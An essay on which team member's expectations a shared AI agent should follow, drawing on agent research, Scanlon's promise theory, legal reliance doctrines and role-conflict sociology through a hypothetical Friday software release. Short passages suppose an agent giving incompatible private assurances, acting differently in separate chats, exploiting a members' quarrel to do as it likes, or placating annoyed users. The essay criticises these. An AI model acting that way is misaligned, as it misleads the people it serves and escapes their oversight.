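# Whose expectations a shared AI agent should follow when team members disagree

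## One agent, several people who expect different things

A shared agent is an AI system that takes requests from several people and acts for all of them. These people rarely expect exactly the same behavior from it, and sometimes it can satisfy only one of their expectations. What it should do then is partly a technical question about planning and prediction and partly an old question about authority in groups.

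In a hypothetical software team of three, Ana, Ben and Chloe share an agent that can release software to their customers. On Friday evening a fix is ready, but one minor test fails. (A test is a small program that checks whether the software still behaves as it should.) Ana predicts that the agent will release the fix tonight, and she has promised it to a customer by Saturday morning. Ben predicts that the agent will wait until someone repairs the test, and he has kept Saturday morning free to do it. Chloe, who handles failures in the running system, predicts that the agent will wait until Monday, and she has gone to the mountains without her laptop. None of them has told the others, because each thinks their own prediction is obvious.

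At most one of them can be right. Ben and Chloe both think that nothing will go out on Friday night. But around noon on Saturday, once Ben has repaired the test, he expects a release and Chloe does not.

### What an agent is, and whom it acts for

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat would qualify, so writers on AI usually use a narrower definition, though no definition is widely accepted. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of systems in use, lists four typical properties of an agent: it can reach a goal without being told exactly how, its actions affect the world with little human mediation, it behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, and it plans over many steps.

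The Friday agent has all four, and the lack of exact instructions causes the trouble. Somebody told it to get fixes out but didn't say what to do about a minor failing test at the end of the week, and three people each expect something different.

The catalogue's later edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), includes only systems that can do most tasks independently but still rely on their principal for critical decisions. That wording assumes a single principal. It doesn't specify whether a release with one failing test is a critical decision or, if it is, which of three people should make it.

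A principal is a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. This usage follows *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic distinguishes principals from people whose interests the model should consider but on whose behalf it does not act. Ana's customer is in the second group, wanting the fix tonight but unable to order the agent to release it. A member is a person on the team that the agent works with. Ana, Ben and Chloe are both members and principals, while a contractor who reads the same chat but has no say over releases might be only a member.

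Anthropic also ranks types of principals roughly by how much trust they get, with the company itself first, then operators (the businesses that build on the model), then users. All three team members are users, so this ranking does not put any of them above the others. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person using an AI system may not be the one who chose its level of autonomy, who benefits from it, or who is responsible for the consequences. Here, Ana benefits most from a quick release, and Chloe is responsible if the release goes badly.

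### Where the predictions come from

People predict an agent's behaviour from their model of it, meaning their picture of its goals, abilities and rules. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) builds a theory of human-machine cooperation on this idea. A person expects the agent to do what would be sensible given the goals and rules they think it has, but the agent plans from its actual goals and rules. When these differ from the person's model, a good plan can look baffling to that person.

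Ana remembers the agent releasing software in March with a similar test failure, and concludes that it treats failures in minor tests as warnings. Ben believes that every test must pass. Chloe has never seen a weekend release and assumes there is a rule against them. All three reason soundly from what they know, but the agent's actual rules may not match what any of them believes.

Members of the same team can easily come to expect different things from the same agent. The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see, and teammates see different things. Teammates also have different habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how independently they let their coding agents work, and the answers varied much more between developers than between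 kinds of work. The answers show what developers allow rather than what they expect an agent to do, but someone who has let agents run unattended all year will probably expect an agent to do more without asking than someone who has approved every step. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, a study at a large technology company, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) found that teams that have shared an agent do not seem to converge on a single view of it either.

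### Why one user has it easier

An assistant with one user can still surprise that user, but the problem is easy to fix. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) describes how a good collaborator responds to an AI system's mistake by guessing what information the system lacked and revising their understanding of the system. If Ana worked alone, she would be annoyed once, learn how the agent treats failing tests, and tell it what she prefers. Nobody else's weekend would depend on how well she understood the agent.

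Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put the contrast formally. With one principal, every possible action *a* has a single value *u(a)*, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. With several, each person *i* has a separate value function *Uᵢ*, and the agent has to maximise a weighted sum,

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + w₃U₃(a),

over the actions that the rules permit. The weights *w* say how much each person counts. Some invented numbers show how much work they do:

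| Action | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Equal weights | Ana counts double | Chloe counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release tonight | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 | **23** | 13 |
| Hold until the test passes | 4 | 10 | 2 | **16** | 20 | 18 |
| Wait until Monday | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 | **25** |

Everyone's wishes are the same in every column, yet each action wins in one of them. Yang and colleagues take the weights as given, which is reasonable for testing whether models follow a stated policy, but a team that has never discussed how to weigh its members' wishes has no weights to give the agent.

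Training also biases current models towards the simple case of a single user. Yang and colleagues explain that the standard training format has one slot for "the user", so messages from several people usually go into that slot together with names attached, and that training then typically rewards the model on a single scale of better and worse.

Access to other systems also used to depend on there being one user, because a personal assistant can borrow its user's accounts. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, a post about the company's shared assistant for team chat, explains that several people may be steering the agent at once, and no single person's permissions are always the right ones to borrow. Anthropic therefore gives the agent its own accounts. This settles which systems the agent can reach, but not when it should act. For example, an agent with permission to release software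 could do so tonight, on Saturday or on Monday.

Giving each member a separate agent may not return the team to the easy case. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single shared agent with separate agents that could message one another in four simulated settings, and the separate agents produced worse results for the group in every one. In a setting close to the Friday case, four users each want a code change merged before a release freeze, but the test machines cannot get through all four in time. Separate agents achieved 81% of the value of the best feasible plan with one Claude model and 78% with another, against 92% and 93% for a single agent. The separate agents reached 97% when they had a lead, knew the release manager's order of priority, and heard at the start which change to drop. So separate agents can work well, but only after somebody has ranked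 the requests, which nobody has done for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

### Three disagreements that sound alike

Suppose Ben writes in the team chat, "That isn't going out tonight, is it?" He may be checking a prediction, objecting to a release he thinks the agent has no right to make, or just hoping for an evening without alarms.

When people disagree about what the agent *will* do, they disagree about a fact. Everyone will know who was right by Monday, or sooner if the agent announces its plan. People can disagree about this while agreeing on everything else. Ana, Ben and Chloe might all want whatever harms customers least, and all accept that the agent should decide, but still hold different beliefs about its rules.

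What the agent *should* do is another matter, and here a person may keep to a view even after the agent has acted against it. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied such views among 448 developers at Microsoft, using a five-level scale of who decides and who acts:

1. The person does everything.
2. The AI suggests, and the person decides and acts.
3. The AI may act, but the result takes effect only after the person signs off.
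4. The AI decides and acts, and the person keeps a veto.
5. The AI decides and acts on its own.

The median developer wanted to keep sign-off, while a minority would accept a veto or full automation. The difference matters when nobody responds on a Friday evening, because a release that needs sign-off waits, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Choudhuri and colleagues inferred these limits from developers' written answers about their own work, where wide disagreement does little harm because people can set their personal tools as they like. But a shared agent can follow only one of these rules for any given release.

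Members also differ in what they *want* from the work. Ana wants her customer to have the fix, Ben wants a clean set of tests, and Chloe wants a system that stays up while she is away. These are the values in the table above, and the act that serves them best may be one that nobody predicted. For example, the agent might release the fix to Ana's customer alone. This would surprise all three members, but it could suit them better than any of the acts they had in mind.

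An agent that mistakes one kind of disagreement for another will choose the wrong remedy. An accurate announcement ends a disagreement over predictions, but it doesn't reconcile what people want. It may also start a disagreement over what the agent should do, since Chloe can object to a Friday release only once she knows about it.

### Act, disclose or defer

The agent has three responses open to it, and it can combine them.

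The agent can act as one member expects. If it releases tonight, Ana keeps her promise, but Ben wastes his Saturday and Chloe is responsible for a system that changed while she was out of reach. If it holds until the test passes, Ben's plan works, but Ana has to explain a delay to her customer and Chloe still gets a weekend release. If it waits until Monday, Chloe avoids a weekend release, but Ana breaks her promise and Ben repairs the test on Saturday for nothing. Acting is quick and doesn't interrupt anyone on Friday evening, but two people find out only after their plans have failed.

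The agent can disclose, which means telling the members what it will do or that they expect different things of it. This option comes from research on robots with a single observer. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), the robot can either produce a plan closer to the one the person expects or explain itself until the person's model changes and the original plan makes sense. Explaining may require too much communication. With three observers the choice gets harder, because a plan that moves towards Ana's expectation can move away from Chloe's. A message at six o'clock on Friday would let Ana warn her customer and let Ben keep or cancel his morning. It would not help Chloe, who is not reading messages, and Ana and Ben may spend the evening arguing.

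The agent can also defer to a person by asking, waiting or stopping. Products already offer this. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), for example, describes how a team can require the agent to ask permission before sensitive steps such as sending an email. Deferring often isn't neutral. Ana will say yes if the agent asks her, but Chloe won't answer until Monday, which would lead to the outcome she predicted. While the agent waits for anyone to answer, the fix stays unreleased and Ana's Saturday deadline gets closer.

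The person who answers may not think hard, either. Wu and colleagues report that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. If Ana said yes at eight on a Friday evening, she would become responsible for the decision without necessarily improving it.

In 2026 the large AI companies began selling shared agents for team chat. OpenAI introduced its workspace agents in April, and Anthropic followed in June with *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Claude Tag puts one Claude in each channel of the chat program Slack, where it can work on a project for hours or days. One of the people Qadri and colleagues interviewed compared a shared agent to an intern with nine people giving instructions. Anthropic says anyone in a Claude Tag channel can redirect or stop a running task, so Ben and Chloe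 can change any task Ana starts there.

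## Expectations as predictions and expectations as claims

"I expect the agent to wait" can mean that the speaker thinks the agent will wait, which is a predictive expectation, or that the speaker thinks it should wait because it owes this to someone, which is a normative expectation. Suppose the agent releases the fix on Friday night. Ben sees the notice, concludes that minor tests count for less than he thought, and plans his next weekend differently. When Chloe sees it on Monday, she also learns that weekend releases happen, but she still believes they shouldn't.

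In *A Sociological Theory of Law* (2014, first published in German in 1972), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished cognitive from normative expectations by what people do after a disappointment. Someone with a cognitive expectation revises it. Someone with a normative expectation keeps it and blames the other party, which *Legal Function from the Perspective of Luhmann's Social System Theory* describes as "not learning". Law helps people keep their normative expectations, and Cordero (2020), in *The Negative Dialectics of Law*, calls this stabilizing them. For example, a tenant whose landlord keeps the deposit doesn't have to stop expecting landlords to return deposits.

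Luhmann's test classifies attitudes but does not determine who is right. Ben could insist for weeks that the agent owed him a delay and still be mistaken.

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, uses similar words differently. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) call what we expect others to do empirical expectations, which match predictive ones. Their normative expectations are what we believe *others think we ought to do*. In Luhmann's sense, Chloe holds a normative expectation about the agent, whereas in Bicchieri's sense the agent holds one, which is a belief about Chloe's opinion. That belief can be false, and a sensible holder drops it when Chloe says otherwise, so it is a cognitive expectation by Luhmann's test.

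Unlike Luhmann, Bicchieri wants to explain why people follow norms. *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, reports that people prefer to conform on condition that they believe others do so and believe others think they should. An agent that chose this way would get no guidance on Friday, since the team has no common practice or opinion. Luhmann's sense of expectation fits what Ana, Ben and Chloe want from the agent, and Bicchieri's fits what the agent has to find out about them.

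### Four combinations

Whether a team member predicts that the agent will do something is separate from whether the agent owes it to them. Small changes to the Friday story produce all four combinations.

The agent tells Ben that it will hold the fix until he has repaired the test. Ben now predicts that the agent will wait, and he is also entitled to have it wait. If the agent releases the fix anyway, it both surprises and wrongs him.

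Ana remembers the release in March and predicts another, though nobody told her that the agent would do the same again. If it waits, her prediction will be wrong and she will have an awkward call with her customer, but she wasn't owed the release.

People can be owed something they no longer predict. Suppose the team agreed in spring that the agent would text Chloe before any release while she is away, and it has since failed to do so twice. Chloe has stopped counting on the text and asks Ben to phone her instead, but she still has a claim to the text. An agent that considered only predictions would miss this, because nobody would be surprised if it failed to text her a third time.

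No member expects a release to Ana's customer alone, whether as a prediction or as a claim. Nobody has a right to it either, so the case for it has to rest on what the members want.

### Why being predictable is not the same as conforming

A mere prediction can still seem to give the agent a reason to conform. The argument starts from research on teams, in particular from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, and from a companion chapter by Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. In full it would run as follows:

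1. When people's work is interdependent, they can plan their own actions only if they can predict what the others will do.
2. So everyone on the team has a responsibility to be reasonably predictable.
3. An agent on the team has this responsibility too.
4. An agent is predictable to a member if it does what the member predicted.
5. So the agent should do what members predict.

The two 2004 works support steps 1 to 3. Their evidence includes the most automated airliner cockpits, where pilots have wondered what the automation was doing and what it would do next. Neither work includes steps 4 and 5, though these can seem to follow from the first three. Klein, Woods and colleagues write that agents "must conform to the operators' needs", but they are discussing who should bear the effort of coordinating. Ben needs to know on Friday evening whether to set his alarm, and he can learn that from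 a message as well as from a release.

Once predictions diverge, step 5 is impossible to follow, because on Friday it requires the agent to do three incompatible things. "Predictable" always means predictable *to someone*, and step 5 doesn't specify to whom. That omission makes no difference when there is a single operator. One could weaken step 5 to "surprise people as little as possible", but the agent would then need a way to measure surprise and compare Ana's with Chloe's, which steps 1 to 3 don't provide.

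Step 4 is doubtful even with one observer, because an agent can also become predictable by correcting the observer's prediction in advance. Klein, Woods and colleagues want agents to make their upcoming actions obvious. They also describe a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to work together, under which the parties repair faulty shared beliefs when they detect them. In their example, a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the emergency blinkers to show other drivers that the usual predictions don't hold. The driver still doesn't conform to their expectations, but the signal means they don't have to rely on false ones.

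What the premises support, then, is a duty to warn people in time.

An agent is also harder to keep predictable when it works with a team than with one operator. Klein, Woods and colleagues want team members to be directable, meaning that others can change what they do as conditions change. But if Ana redirects the agent at five o'clock, it immediately becomes less predictable to Ben. Klein, Woods and colleagues also warn that a more adaptable agent may be less predictable, and if an agent adapts to three people's habits, each of them has to account for the habits of the other two. The companion chapter lists precedent, the way a team has handled things before, among the devices that coordinate people. Precedent works for those who were there, so Ana, who saw the March release, has a precedent that Chloe lacks.

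### When a prediction becomes a claim

In another example from the companion chapter, Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way, and Alice agrees that he can follow her car. She must now drive more slowly and signal to him before leaving the route. A stranger might also follow her, guessing from her bumper sticker that she lives nearby. If she turns off, Bob has a complaint but the stranger doesn't. Alice led Bob to expect her help, and she knew he had set off without directions because of it.

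Cause, reliance and knowledge turn Bob's prediction into a claim, and on Friday no member has all of them. Ana's prediction comes from something the agent did, and she has relied on it by making a promise to her customer, but the agent doesn't know about the promise. Ben formed his view of the rules himself and told nobody that he was keeping Saturday free. Chloe has relied most heavily of all, on a rule that she inferred. The agent may see from a calendar that she is away, but not that she thought it was safe to go. (For an AI agent, a modest reading of "knows" will do: it has the information and the information affects what it does.)

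The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a more exact account of when an expectation binds. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out in full, has six conditions. Applied to Ben, they are:

1. The agent deliberately leads Ben to expect that it will hold the fix unless he agrees to a release.
2. It knows that Ben wants to be sure of this.
3. It is trying to make him sure, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
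4. Ben is aware of these aims and beliefs.
5. The agent wants him to be aware of them, and knows that he is.
6. Ben knows this as well.

The agent must then hold the fix unless Ben consents to a release or there is some special justification. The last three conditions only ensure that nothing is hidden. Two messages can satisfy all the conditions. Ben writes, "Can you hold it until I've repaired the test?" and the agent replies, "Yes, I'll hold it."

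Scanlon's Principle F doesn't list reliance as a condition. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains why with Scanlon's example of a man who asks you not to reveal an embarrassing secret. He would have done nothing differently without your promise, but you still owe him silence. Scanlon's other principles cover expectations that people cause in looser ways and let them choose between warning the other person and compensating them, while Principle F requires them to do what they promised.

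Scanlon defends this duty by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. People have strong reasons to want assurance, and a speaker can easily avoid the duty by adding that they may change their mind, as Thomsen (2011) explains in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*. An agent can add that caveat without effort, but if it always did, Ben could never rely on what it says to plan his Saturday.

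The duty is owed to the person assured, who alone can forgive a breach, as van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*. If a shared agent breaches a duty it owes to Ben, Ana can't forgive it on his behalf.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that Principle F is circular, because Ben is confident that the agent will wait only because it is obliged to, but it is obliged to only if Ben is confident that it will. They would avoid this by giving Ben a separate reason for confidence, the existing social practice of keeping promises. Van Roojen replies that the assurance and the obligation can arise together. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, also rejects the charge of circularity, but argues that Scanlon's theory wrongly denies some people the ability to make binding promises. The circularity matters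 less for a software agent whose record team members can inspect. If the agent has kept its last forty commitments, for example, Ben has a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on Principle F.

Scanlon's own case of the profligate pal, who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one, is a harder problem for his theory. Principle F produces no duty without an expectation, so an unreliable agent would owe its team less than a reliable one. That is plainly the wrong answer about Chloe's text messages. David Owens's rival theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, handles this case better. It holds that a promise gives its recipient authority over the act, and people often want that authority for its own sake, whatever they expect the promiser to do.

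Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, objects that Scanlon's conditions are too weak. Jacob, a high school senior, calms his worried father by listing his reasons for not joining the army: bad shins, pacifism, a girlfriend, college. He is sincere but doesn't promise. Later his reasons no longer hold, and he decides to enlist. He seems to have met Scanlon's conditions, yet Lewinsohn thinks that what he said gave him no obligation to his father. An agent can reassure Ben in the same way by saying that it sees no reason to release tonight because nothing is urgent. That would no longer be true if the customer's system failed at nine.

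Lewinsohn is persuasive about Jacob, but whether to go to war is an unusually personal decision. A release affects the whole team, and the agent has no private life to protect. The agent may be free to change its plan at nine o'clock, but it should at least tell Ben.

### How courts treat reliance

Courts vary how much they award a person whose expectations were disappointed. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints the American rule, section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law. Under this rule, a promise can bind without a bargain if the person making it should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement avoids injustice. The person who acts on it may be a third party, which would include Ana's customer. In one of the rule's illustrations, a distributor wrongly tells a man that he is about to become a radio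 dealer, and the man spends $1,150 getting ready. He recovers the $1,150 but not the profit he would have made on the radios. By analogy, an agent that misled Ben might owe him a morning's work on something else rather than a halt to the release.

Conduct can support a claim along with words. In *Harvey v. Dow*, which Open Casebook also reprints, a Maine couple had spoken vaguely of giving land to their children. Their daughter then built a house on it for about $200,000, and her father did much of the construction. The trial court found the promises too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court sent the case back because the trial court's findings had not addressed the parents' conduct. An agent that helps Ben schedule his Saturday repair is in a similar position to the father, even if it never says "I'll wait".

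The weak point of such rules is deciding which reliance deserves protection. A law article also called *Promissory Estoppel* objects to defining a promise as whatever leads someone "justifiably to expect" conduct, because the definition assumes what it is meant to establish. The legal scholar Mark Gergen, writing on careless misstatements, looks instead at whether one party *invited* the other to rely. This helps with Chloe's case, because nobody invited her to rely on a weekend rule.

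The English doctrine of legitimate expectation is closer to the position of a shared agent, because it concerns public authorities, which serve many people at once. A legitimate expectation can come from an express promise or from past practice (Moffett, *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations*). In 2019 the UK Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the case of Geraldine Finucane, after the government promised a public inquiry into her husband's murder and then decided against one. The court held that she had a legitimate expectation of the inquiry, but she lost on this point because she had not shown bad faith or a lack of genuine policy grounds. Lord Kerr said that an authority may depart from a clear undertaking only if it is fair to do so, and that reliance on the undertaking bears on fairness (Goudie, *Legitimate Expectation*, 2019).

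Judges have disagreed about whether reliance is also a precondition. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Finucane* (2019) defends the view that it isn't, against an earlier judgment by Lord Carnwath. *Stuck at a Crossroad* (2021) describes one possible future in which the doctrine covers little more than precise promises to small groups. A critic could also object that the court called Finucane's expectation legitimate, yet Finucane did not get the inquiry. But an agent with several principals needs some way to set aside even a legitimate expectation, because otherwise a careless message to one member could bind it against all the others.

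Scanlon and the courts together suggest a graded rule. If the agent has openly assured someone that it will do something, it must do it unless that person releases it or it has a reason not to that would be fair to that person too. If the agent only led someone to predict what it would do, or only knows that someone is relying on such a prediction, it owes that person a warning, or help with the loss if it is too late for a warning. A prediction that it neither caused nor knows about creates no claim.

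### Hard cases

**A mistaken expectation.** Chloe believes in a rule that doesn't exist. If the agent learns this on Thursday, it should tell her before she packs, but it doesn't have to obey the rule. That a careful colleague would have checked is a poor excuse for silence. *A Wrong Turn* (2018) criticizes American courts for accepting a similar excuse in fraud cases, where a deceiver can escape liability by showing that a reasonable person would not have been fooled. The agent isn't committing fraud, but if it uses this excuse, the people who understand the agent least will suffer most. If it learns of Chloe's mistake only on Friday night, it can ask Ben to cover for her.

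For months the agent has put Ana's requests first. It has led her to expect this favouritism, she relies on it, and the agent knows she does, so the graded rule entitles her to a warning that the practice will end. If the agent had openly assured her that she would always come first, Principle F would seem to oblige it to keep favouring her at Ben's and Chloe's expense. But Scanlon's list of special justifications, which Lewinsohn reproduces, includes cases where the promised act is immoral, and unfairness to the others may qualify. Public law supports a similar conclusion on different grounds. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that authorities have a general duty to treat like cases alike, separate from anything they have led people to expect. However, if someone with the authority to set priorities had put Ana first, the cases would not be alike.

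Expectations can form from past errors. Suppose the March release was a mistake because the agent misread the test result. One mistake hardly establishes a practice, and Ana has no claim to another such release. If it happens five times and nobody comments, her prediction of a sixth is reasonable, and the agent is partly responsible for it. The agent still shouldn't repeat the mistake, but it should tell her so early enough for her to call the customer. It would have been better to tell everyone in March that the release was an error, before anyone could treat it as a precedent.

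**Two incompatible assurances.** At noon the agent assures Ana that the fix will go out tonight. At two, in a separate chat, it assures Ben that it will hold the fix until he has repaired the test. Both exchanges satisfy Principle F, so the agent has two duties and can perform only one. Thomsen explains that on Scanlon's view it is wrong even to lead someone *negligently* into a false expectation, so the agent was already wrong to assure Ben without checking what it had told Ana. That doesn't settle what it should do now. Ana was first, but it would be odd if a message Ben never saw weakened his claim.

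The agent's best option is to ask each of them to free it from its promise. Ben may agree at once if he gets his Saturday back. If both refuse, the agent can compare what each would lose and how much of that loss could be made up. A lost morning is easier to make up than a broken promise to a customer, which favours Ana. But Chloe would still have to answer for the release. The agent promised her nothing, and neither Principle F nor the law of reliance determines how much her responsibility should count.

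## Who has authority over a shared agent

Chloe objects to a Friday release mainly because she is responsible for the running system, rather than because of any promise, and people usually want control over what they are responsible for. She is claiming authority, a recognised right to settle what the agent does on some matter. Ana might get her way by messaging the agent more often than the others do, but that would be influence, not authority. Authority also has a scope, so someone with authority over releases may have no say over hiring.

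If one member has authority over Friday releases, the agent doesn't need to work out whose wishes matter most. It can do what that person decides, even if a different choice would be better for the three of them. But teams recognise more than one basis for authority.

### Four sources of authority

Suppose that in the Friday story Ana leads the team, Ben wrote the fix, and Chloe, as before, handles failures in the running system. The head of engineering is on holiday and has put Dev, a contractor, in charge of this weekend's releases. Dev would send the fix only to Ana's customer.

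| Source of authority | What it rests on | Who decides | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | A position above the others | Ana | Releases tonight |
| Subject matter | Responsibility for a kind of question | Chloe | Waits until Monday |
| Ownership of the task | Responsibility for this piece of work | Ben | Holds until the test passes |
| Delegation | A grant from someone with authority | Dev | Releases to one customer |

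Every row describes an ordinary way to run a team, and there is no obvious general ranking among them. Delegation only passes on authority that someone already has, so Dev can overrule Chloe only if the head of engineering could. People with higher rank can decide a great deal, but they often defer to expertise. A hospital director outranks the surgeons but doesn't tell them where to cut. Owning a piece of work lets someone decide how to do it, and perhaps whether to do it at all, but writing the fix doesn't obviously entitle Ben to decide when Chloe's system changes.

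A team can also avoid competing claims by giving each member authority over a different part of the decision. In a factory, a superintendent might assign a job, engineers set the tolerances, and inspectors judge the result. On Friday, Ana could decide how urgent the fix is, Ben whether it is finished, and Chloe when the running system may change. A release would then need approval from both Ben and Chloe, and it would wait until Monday because Chloe is away.

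This works only if people agree on what kind of question a release is. Ana sees a customer deadline, Ben sees unfinished work, Chloe sees a change to a live system, and all of them are right. Lawyers have a similar problem with their clients. Singer's *When Does the Client Get to Call the Shots?* discusses a professional rule under which the client generally decides the objectives and the lawyer generally decides the means. Singer remarks that the rule at least tries to draw that line, and gives the example of a firm that may or may not have to file a motion expected to fail. Releasing the fix by Saturday could likewise be an objective or just a means of keeping a customer.

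### What people do when others expect incompatible things of them

People in ordinary jobs often face role conflict, in which different people have incompatible expectations of the same role. For example, teachers may expect a school superintendent to recommend a large pay rise while the school board expects a small one. Early sociologists of roles mostly missed such conflicts because they assumed that everyone agreed on what a position required.

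Gross, Mason and McEachern (1958), in *Explorations in role analysis*, interviewed 105 school superintendents in Massachusetts about four such conflicts: whom to hire and promote, how many evenings to spend on the job, what pay rise to recommend for teachers, and whether the budget should follow the schools' needs or the town's finances. A superintendent could satisfy one side, satisfy the other, compromise, or avoid doing what either wanted.

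Their theory predicts the superintendent's choice from three factors: legitimacy, sanctions, and personal orientation. Legitimacy is whether the superintendent thinks the other people have a right to hold the expectation, and sanctions are the penalties the superintendent foresees for disappointing them. A superintendent with a "moral" orientation puts legitimacy first, an "expedient" one puts sanctions first, and a "moral-expedient" one weighs both.

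Suppose the teachers have a right to expect a large pay rise and the board has no right to expect a small one, but the board can make the superintendent's life much harder. The theory predicts that a moral superintendent will side with the teachers, an expedient one will side with the board, and a moral-expedient one will compromise. It also predicts compromise from a moral superintendent who thinks both sides have a right to their expectations, and avoidance from one who thinks neither side does.

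The theory correctly predicted an impressive 91% of the choices, but the superintendents reported both the pressures on them and how they responded, so the two reports are not independent. A superintendent who had sided with the teachers might well remember the teachers' demand as the more legitimate one.

Later researchers tested the theory in other jobs. Delbert Miller and Fremont Shull studied business and labour leaders, and Howard Ehrlich studied state police troopers in Michigan. Rinehart (1961), in *An Analysis of Selected Role Conflict Variables*, gave a questionnaire to 58 Michigan police recruits in their first week of training. The questionnaire covered five conflicts, such as whether to report a negligent colleague, and asked what each of nine groups would expect.

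These studies measured legitimacy with different questions from the original's, so they don't straightforwardly repeat it. Rinehart shows why this matters with a police post whose commander made troopers wash their patrol cars after every patrol, even when the cars were clean. Gross and colleagues would have asked whether the commander had a *right to expect* this. Miller and Shull would have asked whether it was *right and reasonable*, and Ehrlich whether the troopers were *accountable* to the commander for it. A trooper could sensibly answer yes to the first and third questions but no to the second.

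A shared agent also needs to distinguish whether someone has authority from whether their request is reasonable. Ana may have the authority to order a Friday release even if the order is unreasonable, and Ben may make a reasonable request that he has no authority to enforce.

Sanctions were also hard to measure. Ehrlich asked troopers what people would do if a trooper disappointed them, but had to drop the question because the troopers couldn't answer it coherently. If people often don't know what penalties they face, a theory that predicts behaviour from expected penalties is less useful than its success with superintendents suggests.

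Conflicts of this kind are common, though. In a dissertation on the superintendents of intermediate school districts, LaVerne Boss found potential role conflict on more than a third of the items studied. Robert Kahn and colleagues reported a national survey of American workers in *Organizational Stress* (1964), in which nearly half said they were sometimes caught between people who wanted different things. Kahn's team called this inter-sender conflict, to distinguish it from cases where one person makes incompatible demands, where someone's roles clash, or where a job clashes with its holder's values. The team also closely studied 53 people and the colleagues who made demands on them. People under heavy conflict tended to trust those colleagues less and communicate with them less, which presumably made the conflict harder to resolve.

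An agent that fears no sanctions should resemble the moral superintendent, asking who has a right to expect what rather than favouring whoever can complain the loudest. Training may still teach a model to placate annoyed users, so a lack of fear doesn't guarantee this. The agent would also lose some information. If Chloe threatens to take the matter to the head of engineering, she shows how much the release matters to her and that she thinks she has authority over it. The agent should take note of both, even though the threat itself gives it no reason to obey.

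The theory also describes what superintendents did, whether or not it was right. If both Ana and Chloe have legitimate expectations, a moral superintendent would look for a compromise. One option might be to release the fix to one customer, but that could leave Ana with an untested fix and Chloe with a weekend failure.

### How Merton thought people cope

In *The Role-Set* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why positions that face conflicting demands remain workable. He used the term "role-set" for all the relationships that come with a single position. A schoolteacher, for example, deals with pupils, colleagues, the head of the school, the school board and parents. Merton described six mechanisms that make conflicting demands from a role-set easier to bear, and some suit a software agent better than others.

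People in a role-set care to different degrees. A parent with a child in the class follows a teacher's work closely, while a board member may rarely think about it, so the teacher can often satisfy the parent without upsetting the board member. A shared agent can do the same if it has information about who cares. Chloe's silence on Friday could look like indifference, although she is only out of reach.

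The people who have expectations of a teacher also differ in power. A teacher may go along with the most powerful person, or use one powerful group as protection against another. Sometimes opposing groups balance each other and leave the teacher free to act. Most of this depends on the teacher having something to fear, so little of it applies to a shared agent. The agent doesn't need protection, but it should give weight to rank where the team recognises rank as authority.

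Merton's third mechanism is insulation from observation. Nobody watches a teacher all day, so the teacher can behave somewhat differently with different people, and confidentiality protects some of this freedom. An agent with separate private chats could easily do the same, but it shouldn't, because separate chats are how it came to promise Ana a release and Ben a delay. Everyone can also see a release, so the insulation would last only until the agent acted. Merton saw a drawback even for people, since someone nobody can observe is hard to hold to account.

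The members of a teacher's role-set may also discover that they are making contradictory demands. Until then, each may assume that the others want the same thing and blame the teacher for not delivering it. Once they see the contradiction, it is theirs to resolve, and the teacher can step back. This carries over very well to an agent, because it doesn't depend on fear and the agent is often the only party that has heard from everyone.

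But making the conflict visible helps only if the members can then settle it. Ana and Ben could talk at six o'clock and still not know whether either of them may decide for Chloe. Merton also noticed that a person in the middle can be tempted to benefit from a quarrel between the others. An agent could similarly pass on the disagreement and then do as it liked while the members argued, even though nobody had given it that freedom.

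Teachers support one another through associations and professional standards, so a teacher who refuses an improper demand doesn't have to refuse it alone. An agent wouldn't get comparable comfort from another copy of the same model, but a shared standard could still help. If agents at many companies refused to release untested software without approval, a refusal on Friday would look less like a judgement against Ana.

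Finally, someone can abridge their role-set by breaking off relations with some of its members. Merton thought this had limited scope, because the relationships belong to the position, and usually the person leaves instead. An agent shouldn't resolve a conflict by ignoring Chloe, but the team can shorten the list of people who may instruct the agent, and some products let them do so.

### Several principals in law

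Agency law is a useful analogy for a shared AI agent because it has long had rules for human agents who take instructions from more than one person. It is only an analogy, since a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011).
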